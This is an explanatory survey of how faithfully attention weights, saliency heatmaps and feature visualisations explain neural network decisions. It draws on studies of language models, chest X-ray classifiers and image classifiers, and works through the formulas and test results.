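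Bastings and Filippova address their argument to developers who want to know what a model is doing. They say that the papers in the dispute did not usually have a non-expert user in mind, and they allow that attention could be useful for other people and purposes. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster with the help of attention that researchers had trained with human guidance. Attention can help people this way without showing how the model decided. They also note that developers can train a network so that its attention looks unrelated to the words it uses.

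Their argument is about which tool fits the question. They do not claim that saliency methods are reliable in general, and they mention that some violate basic requirements. Only tests can show whether saliency methods answer the question better in practice, and the recent results below are less one-sided than the argument.

### Highlighted parts that count against the answer

The dispute had so far been about how important the highlighted words are. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, asked whether the highlighted part supports the answer. Their test removes the part with the largest weight and measures the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should fall if that part supported the answer, so a rise counts as a violation.

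Raw attention weights failed for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which supplies the sign that attention weights lack, reduced the failure rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

The failure rates need careful interpretation because the test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small. A part with practically no effect would fail about half the time, since a tiny change can go either way. Attention sinks often have little effect, so some failures may come from irrelevant parts of the input rather than parts that opposed the answer. The comparison may also slightly favour weight times gradient, because one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed a part was to set its attention weight to zero, and weight times gradient roughly estimates the effect of doing that. Still, a user who takes the brightest part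 as evidence for the answer would be wrong in a sizeable minority of cases, whether that part was irrelevant or opposed the answer.

Almost every method failed more often as the researchers added layers to the networks. They may therefore be less reliable on today's models, which are far deeper than the classifiers of 2019.

### From small classifiers to language models

Some of the 2019 findings do not apply to transformers. Uniform weights barely hurt several of the old classifiers because a recurrent network had already passed information between the words. A transformer relies on its attention heads for that, and Bastings and Filippova point to evidence that uniform weights badly damage translation systems. But the mixing of information that made weights hard to tie to individual words in 2019 now happens in every layer, and a model has hundreds of heads instead of one. Attention therefore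 has to be judged by tests on the newer models.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares raw attention from the last layer with eight other ways of scoring words, including random scores. It uses versions of Llama and Mistral, which are decoder-only models that generate text one token at a time from the tokens before it. The deletion test removes words from the highest score down. If the scoring method is good, the answer changes early. The insertion test adds words back in the same order, and with a good method the original answer returns early. The scores below are averages over two sets of film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

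| Test | Model | Raw attention | Random scores | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (higher is better) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.286 (erasure) |
| Deletion (higher is better) | Mistral, 7 billion | 0.302 | 0.238 | 0.302 (raw attention) |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Llama, 8 billion | 0.152 | 0.213 | 0.142 (gradient-based) |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Mistral, 7 billion | 0.143 | 0.224 | 0.140 (gradient-based) |

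On average, raw attention did clearly better than random scores and about as well as the alternatives, but results differed greatly between tasks. On BoolQ, where Llama has to find the relevant part of a passage, attention scored 0.239 in the deletion test, compared with 0.229 for random scores and 0.296 for the best gradient-based method.

Huang and Chan's main test, which is gentler, blanks out words at random, with probabilities that depend on each word's score, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. Earlier versions of this test were unfair because methods that gave many words high scores kept more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

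The result depends on whether the test keeps or removes the highly scored words. When the test kept them, attention beat random scores in both smaller models, by 0.493 to 0.427 in one and 0.461 to 0.365 in the other. When it removed them, attention was no better than random in one model (0.768 against 0.779) and barely better in the other (0.507 against 0.499). In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, raw attention had the best average of all methods for keeping words and was a close second for removing them. No method was best in every test, and most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the text. These results weaken the practical case for replacing attention with gradients, but they do not make attention a dependable explanation.

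Removing a word makes a transformer recalculate its attention, which complicates these tests. Huang and Chan therefore ran a version that keeps the attention weights from the original text, so only the content of the words changes. In that version, several methods consistently beat raw attention, though often narrowly. Huang and Chan take this as a sign that some highly weighted words have little effect on the output.

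A more favourable result comes from translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed different kinds of explanation from a trained translation model into the attention mechanism of a smaller "student" model. Attention maps were among the three kinds that improved the student's translations most. However, the researchers computed the maps from finished translations, so the maps could have given the student information about the answer. Attention maps were the easiest kind for another transformer to reproduce. They may have helped partly because they suit the student's attention mechanism, which would be little evidence of what drove the original model.

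### Finding the heads that matter

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a language model that uses a report of an American football game to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One attention head gives high weights to the three distances in the answer (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two other heads give high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

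Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore measure which heads to trust. They remove random parts of many texts and record how much less likely the model becomes to generate its original answer. From these measurements they learn one coefficient for each head, and the score of a passage is then

score = sum over all heads of (coefficient × attention weight).

For a new text, the method only has to read and combine the attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it works about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every text, even where a plain average of the heads is quite inaccurate. So attention weights can contain the information an explanation needs, but the coefficients used to extract it come from removing text and observing the effect.

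A head can also look important when it isn't. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied translations that depend on an earlier sentence. For example, the German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. To test a head, they forced it to put 99% of its weight on the relevant word and checked whether the model chose the correct translation more often.

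Across four language models, the average attention that a head gave to such a word did not necessarily relate to how well the model performed. Maka and colleagues suggest that the models have developed redundant heads, so one can replace another. Testing every head in this way takes thousands of runs even for a small model, so the researchers used gradients to shortlist heads. The shortlists had an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers still ran the intervention on the top-ranked heads.

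### What a weight establishes

If a head gives "not" a weight of 0.9, information could flow from that position through that head. The weight does not show how much information flowed, or whether it came from the word "not" itself. A weight near zero supports the slightly firmer conclusion that the head took very little from that position, unless the vector there was unusually large. The network may still have used the word through another head or position.

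To test whether the answer depended on "not", or whether "not" counted against a positive answer, someone has to change the word and run the model again. Testing a claim about a particular head requires changing that head, as Maka and colleagues did.

Interventions can also mislead. Removing words may make a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Replacing "not" with "very" leaves a normal sentence, but only tests whether the answer depends on having "not" there instead of "very". When a text repeats information, as in the question that mentions sport three times, removing one mention may leave the output unchanged even though the model used that information. To avoid this error, the test must also remove groups of sentences together.

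Interventions are also slow. Testing each word of a 179-word review separately takes 180 runs of the model. On IMDb reviews with the smaller Llama model, Huang and Chan needed 45 seconds per review for a method that blanks out one token at a time, and 0.31 seconds for raw attention. A product that has to show an explanation immediately will tend to show the faster one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' approach seems the most defensible way to produce an immediate explanation from attention, because the developer runs the slow tests in advance and can check how well the resulting scores predict the effect of removing text.

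## How saliency heatmaps are computed and tested

Bastings and Filippova preferred saliency methods to attention weights because they typically trace the whole calculation, from the input to the chosen output. But saliency methods trace it in different ways and can produce quite different heatmaps for the same network and image. Some calculate how sensitive the output score is to each pixel. Others divide the score among the pixels, or hide parts of the image and record how the score changes.

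### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest heatmap colours each pixel by its gradient, the sensitivity of the score S to a small change in that pixel:

heatmap(x) = ∂S/∂x

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and software then turns these gradients into colours. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows them both as absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative numbers. In the absolute version, pixels with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 look the same, although brightening the first would raise the score and brightening the second would lower it.

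Plain gradients often look like static, because in a deep network the gradient can change abruptly from one pixel to the next. The effect grows with depth, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods. SmoothGrad reduces it by adding random noise to the image N times and averaging the heatmaps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σ heatmap(x + noiseᵢ)

The result looks cleaner, but it describes the average sensitivity over many noisy versions of the X-ray, not the sensitivity at the original X-ray.

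### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients also mislead when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Suppose that x measures how dense a shadow on the lung is, and that the network's score rises with density up to 1 and then stays flat:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

For a dense shadow with x = 2, the score is 1. The curve is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and a plain gradient heatmap leaves the shadow blank, even though the score would be 0 without the shadow (x = 0). *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses this function, from earlier work by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, to show why gradients are a poor measure of contribution.

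Real networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment that dimmed 30 photographs and compared the activations inside an image classifier with those for the originals. In the deepest layer, the activations at anything above 60% of full brightness were almost indistinguishable from those at full brightness. The network had already detected most features by that point, so the gradient at full brightness largely misses them.

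Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation by starting from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, often a black image. Software fades the real image in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

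IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

In the example, fading in from a baseline of 0 takes x from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. From a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 all the way and the score is (2 − 1) × 0 = 0. All of these answers are correct, but they answer different questions:

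| Calculation at x = 2 | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | Would a slightly denser or fainter shadow change the score? |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | How steep is the score on average over shadows of widely varying density? |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 | How much did the shadow add, compared with no shadow? |
| Integrated gradients from 1 | 0 | How much did the extra density add, compared with a moderate shadow? |

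A doctor who sees a coloured shadow, or a blank one, is rarely told which question the software asked.

The choice of baseline also affects which pixels can get a score. If the baseline is black, the first factor in the formula is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no score whatever the network does with them. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung is recognised by the dark area of air around it. Integrated gradients from a black baseline would tend to leave that area blank. The number of steps also affects the result, because software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. If it used a single point, the image itself, the answer in the example would fall back to 0.

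### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM doesn't score pixels directly. It uses a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of image classifier in which each layer holds many small grids called channels. Each channel records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each channel k a weight, the average over its grid of the gradient of the class score. It then adds up the channels' activations Aₖ in those proportions and sets negative totals to zero:

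αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over the grid
map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one channel responds to haze and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell where their activations are 4 and 3, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. In a cell where they are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6 and the map shows nothing. A reader therefore can't distinguish a region that counted against pneumonia from one that didn't matter.

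The grid is small. In the chest X-ray benchmark described below, it had 14 × 14 cells, while the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels on each side, so each cell covered an area roughly 143 pixels wide. Software stretches the grid over the image and blends the colours between cells, which produces a soft-edged patch whose outline comes largely from the blending. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) shows the difference on a photograph of a fireboat, where integrated gradients produces a grainy scatter of points and Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob.

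### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity to share out. Starting at the top, each unit j passes its share Rⱼ down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit holds a share of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from below, it passes down 4 and 2. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 10 and −9.9, the total is only 0.1, so a share of 1 turns into 100 and −99. Variants of LRP therefore add a small number to the denominator or favour positive contributions. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used several rules in a single network, changing them from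 layer to layer, so a reader can't know from "LRP" alone exactly how a heatmap was made.

Guided backpropagation is closer to the plain gradient. It discards every negative gradient at each unit on the way back through the network, which gives much sharper pictures, though their mathematical meaning is less clear.

LRP can also give different heatmaps for two networks that always produce the same output for the same input. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* includes such a pair, for which integrated gradients gave identical scores and LRP did not. This is a fault in a heatmap meant to show what the output depends on, but it might not be in one meant to show how the network computes the output, since the two networks compute it differently.

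### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. The simplest is occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. An image of 320 × 320 pixels divided into 40 × 40 patches takes 64 runs of the network, plus one for the original.

LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the results. Let zᵢ be 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME looks for weights wᵢ that minimise

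Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)]² + a penalty for complexity,

where π(z) gives more importance to versions that resemble the original image. The weights become the heatmap.

SHAP borrows its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. It considers every possible set S of other regions, measures how much region i adds to the score v when it joins that set, and averages:

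φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

M is the number of regions. With 50 regions there are more than 10¹⁵ sets, so in practice software tries a sample of them.

These methods can give very different scores for the same image. Suppose an X-ray has a shadow in each lung, and the network gives a probability of pneumonia of 0.7 when both are visible, 0.6 when either one is hidden, and 0.1 when both are hidden. Occlusion hides one shadow at a time and gives each a score of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. SHAP averages this with what a shadow adds when the other is hidden, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it gives each ½ × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3. LIME's scores would fall between the two, depending on how strongly π favours images close to the original. The shadows would look like minor details on the occlusion heatmap but account for nearly all of the predicted probability on the SHAP heatmap.

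Heatmaps can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a published example in which SHAP and integrated gradients differ and it is unclear which is correct. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, point out that dividing an image into squares, irregular patches or single pixels changes what is scored, and therefore the explanation. They chose flat grey to represent a missing region, where others use black or a blur.

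### Randomising the network

If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues based a test on this. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained classifier of photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. After each stage they compared the heatmaps with the originals.

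When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did those from a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies its map by guided backpropagation to add detail. A user could therefore have looked at a crisp picture of a bird without learning anything about the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues also found that such pictures looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that finds sharp transitions without using a neural network.

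With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so even random gradients produce a map that looks like the bird.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate one.

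These results made the randomisation test popular, but later work has weakened the conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that the test images mostly contained a single, centred object. An untrained network may respond to the object because the image contains nothing else, and a trained network should respond to it too, in which case similar heatmaps would be correct for both.

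Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right heatmap was known and differed from what an untrained network would give. In one, each image paired two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test of whether heatmaps change with training. The plain gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful heatmap has to depend on the model, but they worry that a properly designed version of the test may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

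Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test favours noisy heatmaps, because it rewards heatmaps that change when the network is randomised, and noise reliably changes. They proved that a heatmap of random dots, which explains nothing, gets a nearly perfect score on the test when similarity is measured in the usual way. This may be partly why plain gradients did so well. Randomising the upper layers also leaves more of the network intact than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In networks whose layers have bypass connections, randomising one layer sometimes barely changed the output, and in those cases a faithful heatmap should barely change either.

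The test can still rule out some methods. If a method produces the same heatmap whatever the network's weights, on tasks where the heatmap should change, it is unsuitable for inspecting what a network learned. But the test can't rank the methods that pass, and passing is only weak evidence that a method's heatmaps are faithful to the network.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most common alternative alters the image instead of the network. Researchers apply the deletion and insertion tests to pixels instead of words and plot the network's confidence in its original answer. A better heatmap gives a smaller area under the deletion curve, because confidence should drop sharply early on, and a larger area under the insertion curve.

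Suppose a heatmap ranks the four quarters of an image, and the model's confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the quarters are removed in that order. The area under the curve is 0.30. A second heatmap ranks the quarters in reverse, and confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.70. The first heatmap scores better because a lower area is better on this test.

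On a test of this kind, Binder and colleagues found almost the opposite of the randomisation results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Someone would therefore choose a different method depending on which test they had read about.

Deletion tests have to replace the pixels they remove, because an image cannot have missing pixels. As with removed words, the unfamiliar result may itself lower the network's confidence, for instance when a grey square covers part of a lung. Binder and colleagues filled the gaps with patches from a blurred copy of the same image, which looks more natural but leaves some information behind. If the network recognises pneumonia by overall brightness, blurring a region removes hardly any of the evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about a related measure called infidelity,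 whose result depends on the kind of noise the tester chooses.

The choice of fill can also favour particular methods. A method that computes its scores by greying out regions has an advantage in a test that greys out regions. In the X-ray with two shadows, deleting either one lowers the probability only from 0.7 to 0.6, so the curve stays high at first even for a heatmap that marks exactly the right places. Comparing methods with this test makes sense when the fill is the same for all of them, but a single deletion score means little if the fill isn't reported.

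### Why a complete score can be uninformative

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user could, even in principle, rely on a feature's score to learn how the model behaves near a particular input. For example, the user might want to know whether increasing the feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to it at all. Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

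Suppose three models in the shadow example all output 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 2. The first follows the saturating curve, the second rises steadily, with f(x) = x/2, and the third climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 2 to equal f(2) − f(0), so all three models get a score of 1. But at x = 2, a slightly denser shadow would leave the first model's output unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's.

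The first condition is that the method is complete, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. The second is that it is linear in the sense that, if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. Third, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image nearly always does. Fourth, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this fourth condition, but purely linear models do not.

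Under these conditions, suppose a hospital has a rule for deciding from SHAP scores whether a model uses a watermark on its X-ray films. If the rule flags each model that uses the watermark with at least 80% probability, there are also models that ignore the watermark that it wrongly flags with at least 80% probability.

This is a worst-case result because it requires the rule to work for every model in the family. The rule might work better on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores showed the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images.

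The image experiment tested single pixels, but hardly anyone reads a heatmap one pixel at a time. A method that fails on pixels could still be informative about a whole lung, although the theorem also extends to groups of features. Even given the theorem, integrated gradients correctly divides up the difference in the model's output between the image and the baseline. But this doesn't reliably show what would happen if part of the image changed a little, which is how many people would naturally read a red patch. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient does show this reliably.

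Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on ten pixels where a watermark appears more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply. A developer can do that many runs once before release, but not for every X-ray.

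### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers can also test a heatmap by comparing it with the area an expert outlines. In a 2022 study, Adriel Saporta and colleagues did this for seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. They trained networks to detect ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. They left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis that a radiologist can't simply outline. Two radiologists drew reference outlines on the test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how well people agree.

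The researchers used two measures. The stricter one, intersection over union, divides the area two outlines share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heatmap, or the point a radiologist picked as most representative, falls inside the reference outline. The main comparison covered only findings that were present and detected by the network, so that wrong diagnoses would not count against the heatmaps.

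Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, it scored 24.0% below the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% below them on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on overlap and 65.9% on hit rate. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from a stretched grid.

The averages combine results that varied a lot between findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, including by 128% for consolidation. Overlap also isn't a very reliable measure, since even the radiologists' best average was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

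The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, extremely well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the heatmaps' overlap with the reference outlines was only 0.163, and the brightest point fell on a device 35.5% of the time, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90%.

Poor overlap has at least two possible causes, so it doesn't prove that the heatmaps were wrong. The network may have used the device, and the heatmap method failed to show it. Or the network may have used something else that tends to accompany devices, and the heatmap showed this correctly. In that case the fault lies in the model. The heatmap method and the model could also both be at fault. Saporta and colleagues say that these cases can't be distinguished using their data.

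For support devices, the method probably causes at least part of the mismatch with radiologists' outlines. A tube is a thin line, and a grid cell 143 pixels wide can't follow it, so the brightest point can easily land next to it. For other findings, the cause is harder to guess. A network may even use legitimate evidence that radiologists leave outside their outlines. For example, radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by noticing that the normal lung pattern is missing towards the edge of the chest.

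Good overlap is no easier to interpret, because an edge detector would do quite well on a photograph with one object in the middle, even though it has no connection to the model. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to erase the device from the X-ray and see whether the score drops, or build images in which the correct answer is known, as Yona and Greenfeld did.

Results in other areas of medicine are no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a hit rate of 0.41 for Grad-CAM on breast lesions. In five of the 14 studies it covers, the only check was whether the explanations looked plausible.

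### Why a dog, and why not a cat

Even a faithful heatmap may explain something other than what the user asked. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise questions, such as "Why husky?", from contrastive ones, such as "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", and both from the broader question "Why dog?"

For example, suppose a dog's fur adds 3 to both the husky and Shih-tzu scores, while its pointed ears add 1 to the husky score and subtract 1 from the Shih-tzu score. An ordinary heatmap for "husky" would make the fur brightest. But the fur doesn't help to choose between the breeds, because it contributes 3 − 3 = 0 to the difference between their scores. The ears contribute 1 − (−1) = 2, so a contrastive heatmap would highlight the ears and leave the fur blank.

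This may partly explain the problem with Rudin's photograph, where the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked much the same. Each map could have been a fair answer to its own pointwise question, but doctors often have a contrastive one. They know that the lung looks hazy and want to know why the software suggests pneumonia rather than fluid from a failing heart, which can also look hazy.

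Software can compute a contrastive heatmap by explaining the difference between two scores instead of one score. A heatmap for the probability shown to the user is already partly contrastive, even if unintentionally, because that probability depends on the scores of all the competing answers. It can therefore differ from a heatmap for the raw score, and papers use both.

Elisha and colleagues argue that existing measures of faithfulness mostly check pointwise explanations. Deleting the fur lowers the husky score, so a heatmap that highlights fur does well on these measures, even if the user wanted to know why the model chose husky over Shih-tzu. They propose four measures that take the comparison and the level of detail into account, and apply them to ten methods. A developer who adopts these measures still has to find out which question users are asking, since a single heatmap can't answer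 all of them.

### Training networks to give cleaner maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to improve heatmaps by changing the network, whereas most attempts change the heatmap method. They began with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes in an image and concentrates its gradients on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it raised the concentration of plain gradients from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

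Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when noise was added to the image, but less stable by a measure of whether the heatmap stays the same when the network's output hardly changes. Bhusal and colleagues then added a step that blurs the activations in an early layer. This recovered more than half of the lost stability on images of clothing, but very little on CIFAR-10, where the measure rose from 2.33 to 2.55 with adversarial training and fell only to 2.54 with blurring (lower is better). In a study, 65 participants rated the new maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is a finding about plausibility.

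The change that produced cleaner maps also reduced accuracy, from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on a set of larger photographs. A hospital would hardly accept so many more errors to get clearer heatmaps. The cleaner maps also describe a different network, so they don't make the old network's decisions any clearer. The work does show that a messy heatmap can be accurate, because a network's sensitivity is sometimes scattered and erratic.

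### Where, but not what

Even if none of these problems arises and the patch over the lower right lung really did raise the pneumonia score, the doctor still has to guess what the network detected there. Heatmap formulas assign scores to positions, so the colour of a region doesn't show which of its properties mattered.

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the image into connected shapes instead of squares or pixels, and give each shape a size and a name, such as "circle" or "elongated". The software can then report that a fairly large elongated structure added 0.41 to the score, which is more specific than a red patch. Because the names mean the same thing in every image, a developer can also check whether a class generally depends on, say, small circles.

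To compute the 0.41, the software paints the whole structure grey, which removes its texture and brightness along with its shape. The label therefore identifies the structure that mattered, but doesn't establish that its elongated shape affected the network's output.

To find out which property of a region the network used, researchers have to change one property and keep the others the same. They could smooth out the hazy texture of a patch of lung without changing its average brightness, then darken the original patch without changing its texture. If the pneumonia score falls only when the texture is smoothed, the network was probably using texture. A heatmap of the original image could look the same whether the network used texture or brightness.

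## What activation visualisations show about a model

Activation visualisations are meant to show what kind of pattern a unit inside the network responds to, which heatmaps do not show. They help to explain a diagnosis only if the picture accurately represents what the unit responds to and the unit affected that patient's result.

### How software optimises an image

The usual way to make such a picture is activation maximisation. A researcher picks a unit, which can be a single neuron, a whole channel, or the output for a class such as "white shark". Software starts with an image of random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*,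 write the goal as

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation is the left pixel's brightness minus the right one's. If the starting noise is 0.6 and 0.5, the activation is 0.1. The gradient is +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right, so a step of 0.1 changes them to 0.7 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 0.3. After a few more steps the left pixel is white and the right one is black, forming a sharp edge that gives the unit its maximum activation of 1.

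In a deep network, the same procedure without a penalty tends to produce an image that looks like static to people, although the unit responds to it strongly. The penalty makes the image readable but also changes what it shows. If the penalty R is the squared difference between the two pixels and its weight λ is 1, the software maximises d − d², where d is the difference. The maximum is at d = 0.5, so the image shows a soft grey edge, even though a sharp edge would activate the unit twice as much.

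Researchers have tried many such constraints. Blurring the image at every step removes the static, but it also removes genuine edges. A widely used method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017 shifts, rotates and rescales the image during the optimisation, so only patterns that survive these changes remain. Other methods search only among the outputs of a separate image generator. The resulting pictures are very realistic, but it is unclear how much of the realism comes from the generator and how much from the network under study.

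Fel and colleagues designed their method, MACO, for newer networks, for which the 2017 method produces unreadable images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases, which prevents fine patterns from dominating the image. It also crops the image at random and adds noise during the optimisation. When Fel and colleagues left out the cropping and noise, the images' class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. The images people can read are therefore not the ones the network responds to most strongly.

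Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious cue. For instance, if an X-ray network relied on the fine grain of one hospital's scanner, a method that keeps fine detail at its usual level might not show it.

### Real images and plain displays

A simpler approach is to run the network on a large collection of images and show those that activate the unit most. These images are easy to recognise, but features that occur together in the world also occur together in them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear on dogs' faces. Nine photographs of dogs don't show whether the unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Optimised images are supposed to have the advantage of separating the two.

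Both approaches show only what activates the unit most, so they might never show a different pattern that raises its activation to 70% of the maximum. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) discuss this criticism in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

Software can also display a channel's activations for one X-ray as a grid of bright and dark cells. The grid shows where the channel was active for that patient. It doesn't show which pattern the channel responds to. An activation visualisation shows that pattern, but nothing about the patient.

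### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could use the pictures to predict a unit's response. Participants saw images that strongly activated one channel of Inception V1, a photograph classifier, and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. On correct trials, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs than with optimised images. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

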